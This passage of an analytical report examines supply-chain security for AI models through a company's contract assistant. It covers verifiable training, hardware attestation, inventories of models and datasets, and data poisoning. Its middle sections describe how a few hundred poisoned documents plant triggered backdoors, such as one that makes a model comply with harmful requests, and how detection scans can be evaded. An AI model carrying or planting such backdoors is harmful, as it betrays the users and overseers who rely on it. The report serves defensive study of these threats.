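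For the contract assistant, roles are probably more useful than sectors. The company is a customer of the base model's maker and the developer of the adapter. It can ask how the maker trained and tested the base model, but it cannot examine the maker's training data. For the adapter, it can examine every contract question, record every setting and keep each version. These differences would be the same at a bank or a hospital, although a bank's regulator might insist on more evidence.

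## Can the training of a model be verified like a software build?

The strictest check in software security is to repeat the build. Suppose the maintainers of clausecut make their build reproducible and publish the source code, the build settings and the exact version of every tool. Anyone can then rebuild version 2.3.1 on a clean machine and compare the digest of the result with that of the package on PyPI. If the two match, almost certainly nobody added anything during the original build. If they differ, something went wrong on one of the two machines, and a third build will usually show which. Such a rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the planted code was not in the source.

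The check works only if honest rebuilds always match. Training can meet this condition, since engineers have already trained models whose every step an outsider can repeat. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training is "inherently non-reproducible", so a mismatch proves nothing. That is a fair description of how many developers train models today, but it is wrong as a claim about what is possible.

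### Why the same training gives different weights

Much of the variation comes from rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits, but their sums can still depend on the order of addition. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in 32-bit arithmetic, then rounds the sum to 16 bits. One order gives 23.375 and another gives 23.390625.

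A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads. The order in which it combines their results can change the last digit of the total, and that order can depend on the chip, on how many GPUs share the work, and sometimes on which thread finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so a small difference spreads. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes pairs of runs with the same base model and the same random seed, the number that fixes how the data is shuffled. The measured errors of the paired runs matched for two steps and differed from the third step on. The finished models can also differ noticeably. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a retrained model may get examples wrong that the earlier version got right.

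### Is training inherently unrepeatable?

Developers can make training repeatable on a fixed set of machines by computing every sum in a fixed order. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, documents a mode for this. *DASH* (2026) calls such training increasingly standard in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic routines for all of training, with "minimal performance overhead".

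Developers mostly do this to find bugs. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that ByteDance uses to compare two training runs bit by bit and find the first point where they differ. It has diagnosed more than twenty faults in production, including corrupted data that other checks had missed. The tool would be useless if honest runs differed at random, so ByteDance already uses internally the kind of mismatch test that Cesarano and Monperrus think training rules out.

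How much deterministic mode slows training varies widely. The comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2% slowdown for NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software. *DASH* reports that deterministic mode can cut throughput by up to 37.9% in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Its scheduling method recovers some of that loss.

However, an outsider will rarely have the same machines as the model's maker, and a training run that repeats exactly on one type of GPU may produce different results on another. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues solved this for small models, getting identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In their method, the trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the results, and logs the direction of rounding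 in close cases so that an auditor with a different GPU can round the same way.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone can replay any step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Their software fixes the order of every sum, computes each random number directly from the seed and its position, and feeds in the data in the same order however many machines take part. An auditor starts from a published checkpoint, computes each original GPU's share of the work in turn, and compares the hash of the new weights with the published one. Many auditors can each replay a few steps, so nobody has to replay the whole run.

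This is close to a reproducible build, but it is slow. Training took 27.8 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, and the reproducible software was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch, the usual training library. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues used about a tenth as much data as the makers of a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on benchmarks. They also describe their library of reproducible operations as proprietary. An auditor who uses it to replay a step has to trust it, much as someone who rebuilds clausecut has to trust the compiler.

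Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead for models trained with 4-bit numbers. In the example with 100, 0.4 and 0.4, a computer that kept four digits while adding would get 100.8 in either order and could round once at the end. Four-bit numbers have so few digits that GPUs can often add their products without rounding. The software finds the sums that may have been rounded and recalculates them exactly. In runs of 200 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The method made each step take 12% to 61% longer at the larger input sizes they tried, and up to 77% longer at the smaller ones.

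*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and the evidence supports that description better than "inherently non-reproducible". But 200 steps are a small fraction of a real training run, and OPEN-1B is tiny by current standards. The maker of the contract assistant's base model could probably make its training repeatable if it accepted a slower run. It would also have to let auditors see the training data, which many makers will find harder to accept.

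The adapter is much easier to verify because the company has the base model, the contract questions and the training script, and fine-tuning is short. If its developers switch on deterministic mode and record the settings, an assessor can repeat the fine-tuning on the same type of machine and compare digests.

### Checking a run without repeating all of it

One compromise is to re-run parts of the training and accept weights that are close enough. In an early scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier re-runs some stretches and checks that the results match the saved weights within a tolerance. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest differences also leaves room for cheating, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a trainer can forge the evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest comparing a re-run with the expected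 spread of results, which may have the same problem.

Once honest runs match exactly, the tolerance can be zero and a dispute is easy to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer and an auditor each keep hashes of the weights at every checkpoint. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes at the halfway checkpoint, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the interval where the runs first diverged. A judge then only has to repeat the training in that interval.

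In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking to the trainer's own machines. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, hashes the data used in it, and adds both to a signed chain of records. It also replays a random 1% of the updates. In tests with models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times slower. The software almost always caught data that had been inserted, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

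Replaying so few updates is enough because an attacker usually has to tamper with many. If an attacker spreads undeclared documents over 250 updates, the chance that replaying a random 1% of updates misses all of them is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%. With 500 updates, it falls below 1%. The weak point is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter it because they have obfuscated its code.

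In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a model's trainer, because it shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. But *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proving a full training run as "prohibitively expensive" for models of the usual modern design. It instead offers a proof of how well the finished model scores on sequences that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, generating this proof takes 131 seconds for the operations covered. A customer could use it to check the trainer's test results without seeing the model, but would learn nothing about the training.

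For outsourced fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines sealed records with selective replay of the training. The auditor has to see the checkpoints and data for the parts it replays. A company that paid a contractor to train an adapter would probably accept this, since it is the one asking whether the contractor did the agreed work.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they run, using a secret key that the chip maker builds in. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads and shields the virtual machine's memory from everything else on the computer, including the owner's administrator tools. An outsider can check the signature to learn which program was running.

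*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training. Its program runs inside the protected machine, hashes the training records as it reads them, hashes the finished model, and has the processor sign these hashes together with a report from the GPU. If the owner swaps records on the disk, the hashes will show it. Training GPT-2, a small, old language model, took at most 5.6% longer this way, and fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer.

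All of this ran on one GPU, but large models need thousands. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured the slowdown when four protected GPUs train together and must encrypt every message between them. Each step took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2, though tuning brought that down to about three times. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs extend the protection to the direct links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so these figures may already overstate the slowdown.

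A bigger concern is physical access. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a computer's memory and its socket and extract secrets from the protected machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changes to the processor and that waiting for one is unrealistic. Someone who extracts the signing key can sign anything, which in the words of *πCreds* (2026) "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A model maker that trains in its own data centre has the physical access these attacks require, so hardware attestation is more convincing when the model maker rents machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

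| Method | Largest model tested | Extra time | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying steps on any hardware (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters, full run | About 5 times as long | The library of reproducible operations |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion, for 200 steps | 12% to 61% at larger input sizes | The software that checks the sums |
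| Fingerprints and 1% replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% | The recording program on the trainer's machines |
| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | Up to 2.3% | The chip makers, and anyone who can open the computer |

These methods reduce how much of the pipeline an outsider has to take on trust. For Cesarano and Monperrus, that is only the training run, because the steps around it are repeatable. If a maker uses deterministic training, the run can be repeatable too. But if the maker has already trained a base model in the ordinary way, outsiders still have to trust the training run, because nobody can add the missing records afterwards.

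### A faithful run on poisoned data

Verifying that the maker followed the stated procedure does not show that the resulting model is safe. If somebody at the data vendor slipped poisoned rows into the contract questions, a perfect re-run of the fine-tuning will reproduce the backdoor bit for bit. The digests will match, and the secure hardware will still sign. Donaghy and colleagues make the same distinction for OPEN-1B, where an audit can expose undisclosed data but does not remove biases that come from the disclosed data.

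The distinction would matter less if poisoning took a lot of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training set, which for a large model would mean an implausible number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training data with model size, but gave some of the smaller models half or double the proportional amount. They randomly inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

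Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the text with and without the trigger using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

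The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The number of documents needed was about the same for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the smallest, even though the larger model had seen over 20 times as much clean data and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. It also appeared when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with a harmful request when the request was followed by a trigger. Putting many poisoned examples in each update made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model has to learn the behaviour over several updates. If so, an attacker can't easily avoid Liu and Sharma's random replays by concentrating all the poisoned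 examples in a few updates.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so a subtle backdoor in a much larger model may take more documents. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But other types of model are also at risk. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes 16 backdoors trained into an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Every one worked at least 93% of the time with the trigger and at most 13% of the time without it.

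A small fixed number of poisoned documents is easy to miss in a review. Suppose the vendor's dataset has 100,000 contract questions, 250 of them poisoned, and a careful employee reads 400 chosen at random. On average she will see one poisoned question, and she has a 37% chance of seeing none. She would also have to recognise a poisoned question, which might not contain gibberish.

### Finding a backdoor in finished weights

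If nobody can be sure of the data, the next option is to look for the backdoor in the model. Detection has improved considerably in 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic, computed from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model, that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. In all eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some individual part of the weights.

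Other methods that read only the weights do less well. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites TRACE, which needed examples of backdoored models to learn from and reached an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The overview also mentions an audit for models that have had their refusals removed. Its weight signal responds to any low-rank edit, a compact kind of change that many harmless adapters also make.

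Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner runs the suspect model and tries to make it repeat the poisoned examples, relying on the tendency of models to memorise their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a task where the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the suspect model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

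The best detection results come from easier versions of the problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to act, with an AUROC above 0.99, but they were tested on models that researchers had built for the purpose. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), when the researchers already know the trigger, internal features separate prompts that contain it from other prompts almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

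False alarms limit how far anyone can rely on such tools, and many published results don't include a false-alarm rate. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors* checks individual prompts, with a threshold set to flag about 5% of clean ones. If the company's staff ask the contract assistant 200 questions a day, the detector will raise about ten false alarms daily. The problem is worse for a hub that scans every model it hosts. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner finds all of them but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it will flag ten with backdoors and about 500 clean ones, and someone has to investigate them all.

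A scan is still worth running on the base model, particularly if it takes only a few minutes. If it finds a trigger, the company can refuse the model. If it finds nothing, the model probably has no simple backdoor of the kinds researchers have tested, unless the attacker tried to evade that scanner.

### Can testing stand in for provenance?

A buyer with no records could test the model thoroughly. Companies already accept some compiled programs this way when the supplier is obscure or has gone out of business. They run the program in isolation, feed it many inputs and watch what it does.

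Testing is good at finding frequent faults but bad at finding behaviour that somebody has hidden. If the base model misreads one termination clause in twenty, a few hundred sample contracts will reveal it, and no provenance record would. A hidden trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations, which would take about four years to try at a million prompts a second. Guessing a similar trigger doesn't help much, because Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching and fine-tuning backdoors mostly stayed inactive when the prompt contained one.

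A compiled program can hide a secret password just as well from someone who only tries inputs. But a tester can also measure which instructions ran during the tests, and a specialist can take apart any section that never ran and find the comparison with the password. In most models, nearly all the weights contribute to every answer, so there is no unused section to examine. Methods like Khilar's begin to do for models what taking the code apart does for programs, but they are far less mature.

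Tests can't show how a model was trained either. *OVIG* (2026) points out that different training processes can produce similar behaviour, so a model's behaviour doesn't establish that the provider followed the declared process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that tests on a finished model can't reliably confirm or refute that its maker trained it on a particular data record. A company that needs to know whether a recalled dataset went into its base model will have to rely on records made when the model was trained.

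An assessor needs evidence from both provenance and testing, as with software. But provenance answers fewer questions about a model, so the assessor has to rely more on testing. The table separates the questions an assessor would ask about clausecut from those about a model.

| Question | Evidence for clausecut | Evidence for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the producer released? | Digest and signature | The same |
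| Did the stated inputs and steps produce it? | Provenance, or a rebuild with a matching digest | Provenance; a full or partial re-run if the maker made training repeatable and shares the data; otherwise secure hardware |
| Are the inputs sound? | Review of the source code | Checks on where the data came from and for signs of poisoning, neither of which is conclusive |
| Is the result safe to use? | Code review and tests | Tests, backdoor scans and monitoring in use |

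The methods in the first two rows also apply to models. Signing works much as Meiklejohn and colleagues propose. A rebuild check is possible in principle, though almost nobody outside the companies that train models can perform one today. A framework such as SLSA could accept both methods without new principles. SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds for packages, so it would be odd to exclude models for lacking them.

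The last two rows need evidence that a build framework was not designed to collect. A verified build connects the finished package to code that a reviewer has read, but a verified training run connects the finished model only to its data. Even a flawless record therefore does not show how the adapter will behave.

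## Can models and datasets be listed in the same inventory as packages?

A company that can't be sure how its adapter will behave still needs to know which base model and dataset went into it, because either may later be recalled. For packages, this information goes in the SBOM. Most SBOM fields work just as well for models, and the two main formats can already hold packages, models and datasets in one file, although it is harder to get people to fill in the new fields.

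### The G7's elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group worked from August 2025 to February 2026 on the minimum elements of an "SBOM for AI", which ANSSI and the other agencies published in May 2026. The 50 elements fall into seven clusters and add to the general SBOM fields, so the company would have to list the contract assistant's models as well as its 200 packages.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
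|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, such as its author, date and format |
| System | 9 | The whole AI system: its producer, version and components, how data flows between them, and how the system uses that data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, licence, design, training and known limits |
| Datasets | 10 | The identity, content, origin and sensitivity of each dataset used during a model's life |
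| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware if one exists |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, the producer's security policy, and where to look up known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test scores, and operating figures such as uptime |

Many of the model and dataset elements come directly from software. The next table compares them with the eight fields an ordinary SBOM has for each package.

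| Package field | Model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes |
| Version | Yes | No |
| Producer | Yes | Only as part of provenance |
| Identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Hash algorithm | Yes | No |
| Hash value | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Dependency relationship | No element of its own, but a general one in the metadata cluster | Yes, including the tools used to make the dataset |
| *Elements with no package counterpart* | Timestamp, description, properties, inputs and outputs, training properties, external references | Description, content, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity |

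Seven of the 13 model elements and five of the ten dataset elements mirror package fields. The working group also kept some of the software wording. It defines a model's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact", although weights are not executable. Readers can tell only from the example beside the definition that this term means the weights or the model file.

The missing version for datasets could cause trouble. If the data vendor removed poisoned rows from the contract questions and sent a corrected file under the same name, the engineer could tell from the hashes that the two files differ, but not which one is newer.

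Of the elements with no counterpart, data provenance is probably the most useful for security. It covers who contributed to a dataset, how they collected it (by crawling the web, for instance, or under a commercial agreement), and how they cleaned and labelled it. Training properties list the kinds of training a model went through, usually by linking to documentation. Statistical properties, such as averages and variances, are easier to supply but less informative. If 250 of the vendor's 100,000 questions were poisoned and each was twice as long as a normal one, the average length would rise by only 0.25%, which nobody would notice.

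The group puts a model's lineage in the model's description, alongside its capabilities and limitations. A person can read it there, but a program may not be able to trace it. The general dependency element, which also covers derived components, is a better place for it.

### How the formats hold a model

Every component in CycloneDX has a type, and one of the types is a machine-learning model. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose entry lists an earlier model, with its version number, as an ancestor. The entry's model card section gives the task and architecture and points to the training dataset, which is a separate component. According to the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for the format, only models may have a model card section.

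*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares a model card to a nutrition label and an SBOM to an ingredients list. CycloneDX combines the two by attaching the model card to the model's entry in the SBOM.

SPDX groups its fields into profiles, each for one subject, such as licensing or security. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added one profile for AI and one for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group cut 103 candidate fields to 36. These include a model's limitations and training energy use, and a dataset's size, noise and anonymization method. The group made only a few fields compulsory, choosing ones that real projects were likely to have. It left configuration and deployment for a later version because they were hard to capture.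 The new profiles use the same core as the software ones, so SPDX already has a common base with an AI layer.

A single inventory for the contract assistant might look like this, with invented values and most of the packages left out.

| Component | Type | Version and digest | Links to other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract assistant | Application | 4.0 | Needs the packages, the models, the index and the hosted service |
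| clausecut | Library | 2.3.1; 9f2c…41ab | Needs pagefont 0.8 |
| pagefont | Library | 0.8; 77d0…c3e9 | None |
| Base model | Model | 3.1; 5be1…90d7 | Training data withheld by the maker |
| Adapter | Model | 12; e04a…7f26 | Descends from the base model and needs it to run; training data: the contract questions |
| Contract questions | Data | March 2026 release; 1c88…b25f | The vendor's own sources are unknown |
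| Embedding model | Model | 2.0; a3f7…08cc | Training data unknown |
| Index | Data | 16 October 2026; 60b9…d114 | Needs the embedding model with digest a3f7…08cc |
| Hosted model | Service | Unknown; no file | Unknown |

The adapter has two links to the base model because it descends from that model and can't run without it. A fully fine-tuned model would have only the descent link, since it carries its own complete set of weights.

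The row for the index records the dependency that nobody had written down when the engineer installed a new embedding model. An ordinary dependency link is enough to record it, without an AI field. If the company kept separate inventories for software and AI, it would also have to decide which one the index belongs in.

### Is the G7 list a real minimum?

Allan Friedman led work on SBOMs inside the US government before he and Nick Leiserson wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's memo on AIBOMs. They think that many of the elements in the G7 document could belong in a minimum list, but that the document as a whole is not a minimum list.

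They object that the elements are hard to call a baseline because they are "not mandatory". This is their weakest point, because the general SBOM elements from CISA and its partners are also guidance, and people still use them to judge whether an SBOM is complete. The G7 agencies seem to mean only that their document creates no legal duty.

The complaint that some elements are too open-ended is much stronger. Friedman and Leiserson single out security controls and the properties of a model's inputs and outputs. For security controls, one supplier could write "encryption, input filters" and another could link to a forty-page document. Both would have followed the guidance, but no program could compare their answers. The G7's own examples of security controls range from encryption to "administrative measures", which could be almost anything.

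They also criticise how the list was written. The original SBOM elements of 2021 came from an open process that included software companies, open-source developers and security researchers, whereas government experts wrote the G7 list on their own. Friedman helped run the earlier process, so his preference for it is unsurprising, but tool makers are probably more likely to support a list they helped write. Still, an open process doesn't guarantee agreement on what to include. The SPDX working group held 82 open meetings, with 92 participants in all, and produced a good format, but there is still no agreement on which fields every supplier should provide.

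Friedman and Leiserson offer a smaller list to start that discussion.

| | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; download location, or a note that the source is private | Name; version; identifiers |
| Integrity | A digest or something equivalent | The same |
| Terms of use | Sensitivity; licence | Licence |
| Origin | Supplier; creator; supporting documents | Supplier; original maker; lineage; supporting documents |
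| Useful but harder to standardise | Underlying sources; lineage; country of origin; processing history | The model's role, such as base model or adapter |

They leave out training properties, statistical properties and performance figures, but include the dataset version, which the G7 list lacks. They also separate a component's supplier from its creator. For the contract questions, the supplier is the data vendor, but the creator might be a law firm that sold the vendor its old enquiries. Even the simple fields can be complicated, since a dataset that changes daily may need a timestamp instead of a version, and a folder of documents that people keep editing can be awkward to hash.

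Their firmest condition is that an AIBOM must include, or come with, a full SBOM of the same system, down to the software that connects models to other tools. An inventory of models alone would not help when someone finds a flaw in pagefont. Their draft contract terms also reflect that SBOMs are much more developed than AIBOMs. A contractor would have to keep a machine-readable SBOM but could keep its records of models and datasets in any format, as long as it could quickly determine whether a newly reported problem affected its system.

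### Several parents

A merged model has at least two parents, which the inventory formats can easily record. CycloneDX, for example, has a list of ancestors that can include more than one model. But it doesn't require the entry to state how much each parent contributed, so a merge that took 95% of its weights from one model and 5% from another could have the same ancestor list as an equal merge. If one parent turned out to have a backdoor, the engineer would know that the merged model was suspect but would have to test it to learn more.

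A distilled model has none of the large model's weights, so it is unclear whether the large model counts as its parent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group mentions distillation under a model's lineage, but it also asks for the method behind any synthetic data under the dataset's provenance. A developer who had the large model write 50,000 answers and trained the small model on them could reasonably record the large model in either place. If one company lists it as an ancestor and another lists it as the source of a dataset, a search by ancestor will miss the second company's model. The group could fix this by adding a sentence that tells developers to record the large model in both places.

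In a longer chain of models, tracing lineage depends on every maker recording which models theirs was built from. Suppose the base model is a merge, and its maker named only one of the parents. The company's entry for the adapter would be correct, but a search for the other parent would find nothing. Friedman and Leiserson expect lineage to be difficult to document precisely after a merge or extensive retraining, but they include it in their starting list because it is critical for tracing inherited problems.

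### Models that the buyer never sees, and data that nobody will show

The company can fill in very little for the hosted model. The G7 guidance tells the SBOM's author to mark the hash as unknown when they have no access to the file, and the version as unknown when the producer gives none. Even a correct entry can become outdated if the provider changes the model. The system cluster helps a little, since it records which outside services the assistant calls and what data flows to them, so the company would at least know which contracts' contents are sent outside the company.

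Sheh and Geappen suggest that it is more useful to list the organisations behind such components as well as the files. They distinguish a model's creator from its host, and a dataset's creator from whoever hosts it or combines it with other datasets. For the hosted model, the company could record which firm made it and which firm runs it, so that the engineer knows whom to ask when the model's answers change. She would have to take that firm's word, with no digest to check it against, but she would still learn more than she could from a row of fields marked "unknown".

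Secret training data is a different problem, because the information exists but the maker won't share it. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial model makers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields on data origin will often be empty for the models that most people use. They would keep the fields and record the gap as a "known unknown". They hope that a visible gap and pressure from customers will shift the norm towards disclosure.

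One customer's pressure is unlikely to achieve that, but a narrower request has a better chance. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company uneasy about data collected outside any privacy regime. It could ask the maker for a signed assurance or an outside assessment that the data meets certain requirements, without asking to see the data. The contract assistant's owner could likewise ask whether a particular recalled dataset went into the base model. If the maker kept good records, it can answer yes or no without revealing anything else.

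### Should the parent be in the inventory or in the build record?

The company could name the adapter's base model in the inventory, in the fine-tuning provenance, or in both, and Sigstore's developers have discussed which is right. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean treats a model's signature, SLSA provenance and SBOM as separate attestations. The position under discussion for derived models is that the parent should be listed as an ancestor in the child's SBOM, not in the child's build provenance.

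SLSA covers one build at a time, but a model that has been fine-tuned, merged and then quantized has been through three. The provenance of the last build describes only the last step, whereas an inventory can show the whole chain. The proposal would also keep a child model's signature independent of its parent's, since all the child's files are new.

This conflicts with the view of Google's engineers that training is a build and the base model is one of its dependencies. Sigstore's developers accept that SLSA treats fine-tuning this way, but they disagree with the argument, made in a request to SLSA's maintainers, that the base model should therefore appear among the build's resolved dependencies.

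There is a good case for listing the base model in the inventory, but not for leaving it out of the provenance. Whoever writes the inventory may copy the base model's name from a training script, whereas a build platform can sign the digest of the file it actually loaded, which is better evidence. Recording the base model in both places adds about one line and lets a program compare the two digests. A mismatch would indicate either a clerical error or a swapped model.

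### How much do developers fill in?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest study of AIBOMs so far, found that the fields models share with packages are nearly always filled in, while the AI-specific fields are mostly empty. Of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the study covered the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, an open-source generator collected the information available on the model's page and wrote it to a CycloneDX file.

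| Field | Share of AIBOMs that have it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Almost every file had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. A tool that checks only for empty fields would have passed nearly all the files.

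The generator also gives each file a score out of 100. The average was 54.31, but this is inflated because 20 of the points are for items the generator supplies itself, such as the name and version of the file format. No model scored below 46.60. The highest score was 68.70, which 269 models reached, many of them repackaged versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen.

The generator probably overlooked some information. It found no performance metrics in any of the 97,940 cases, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which scored 100 model cards from Hugging Face, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts text may affect which fields appear. The fields it never found, which also include intended use and ethical considerations, are therefore better evidence of how the tool works than of what developers document.

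Missing documentation also causes gaps, so the tool is only partly responsible. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), researchers inspected about 500 model cards by hand. Nearly 68% of the models had no information on training data, and about 85% had none on the training process. Datasets are also poorly documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports an earlier analysis by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, only 3.47% of which described where the data came from. If a model was trained on a dataset without that description, its AIBOM could name the dataset correctly and still not help a reader trace the data's origin.

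The share of models with documentation depends heavily on which models one counts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that over 60% of models across the whole site had no card. A company that picks a popular base model will usually find some documentation, though not necessarily the information it wants.

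*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) also measures lineage across the whole site. Of the 1,922,385 models it covers, 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% declare a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, but every trained model learned from some data, so the low dataset figure reflects missing information. Licence information is also thinner than the 73% in the AIBOM study suggests. In a sample of 6,664 models that *Permissive-Washing* traced through to datasets and applications, 93.4% had no licence file, so a licence entry may often be just a tag with the licence's name.

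An AIBOM with this many blanks fails the coverage test that CISA and its partners set for an SBOM, because failing to find a component in it doesn't show that the component is absent. Suppose the engineer searches the AIBOMs of a hundred models for a recalled dataset and finds it in two. If only 39 of the hundred declare any datasets, she still doesn't know whether the other 61 used it. A separate inventory for AI wouldn't help her, because it would draw on the same model pages, where the information is missing.

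A completed field can also be wrong. Developers write their own model cards, and nobody has to check them. Erfan and colleagues examined 100 of their AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the scores correctly. They did not check whether the entries were true. Neglect probably causes more bad records than deceit. An engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups usually put off documentation, which causes "a lot of pain for us" when somebody has to explain the system later.

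Automation can do part of the work. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that programs at one large software company could fill in 40% of the AIBOM fields for other people's models by collecting data from sites such as Hugging Face. A program can record much more about a company's own models by monitoring their training. Erfan and colleagues describe one such tool, AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, software environment and hashes during a training run and signs the result. If the company had used it for the adapter, the entry for the contract questions would not depend on anyone's memory.

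## Do flaws in models fit vulnerability handling built for software?

An accurate inventory matters most when someone reports a flaw in a component. Security teams' well-practised routine for handling software flaws also works for the code that loads and runs models, but only partly for a backdoor in a model's weights.

### How the routine closes a software flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in weightbox, an invented library that loads model files and is one of the contract assistant's 200 packages. Weightbox is supposed to block any code hidden in a file, but a specially crafted file gets past the check and runs code on the company's server.

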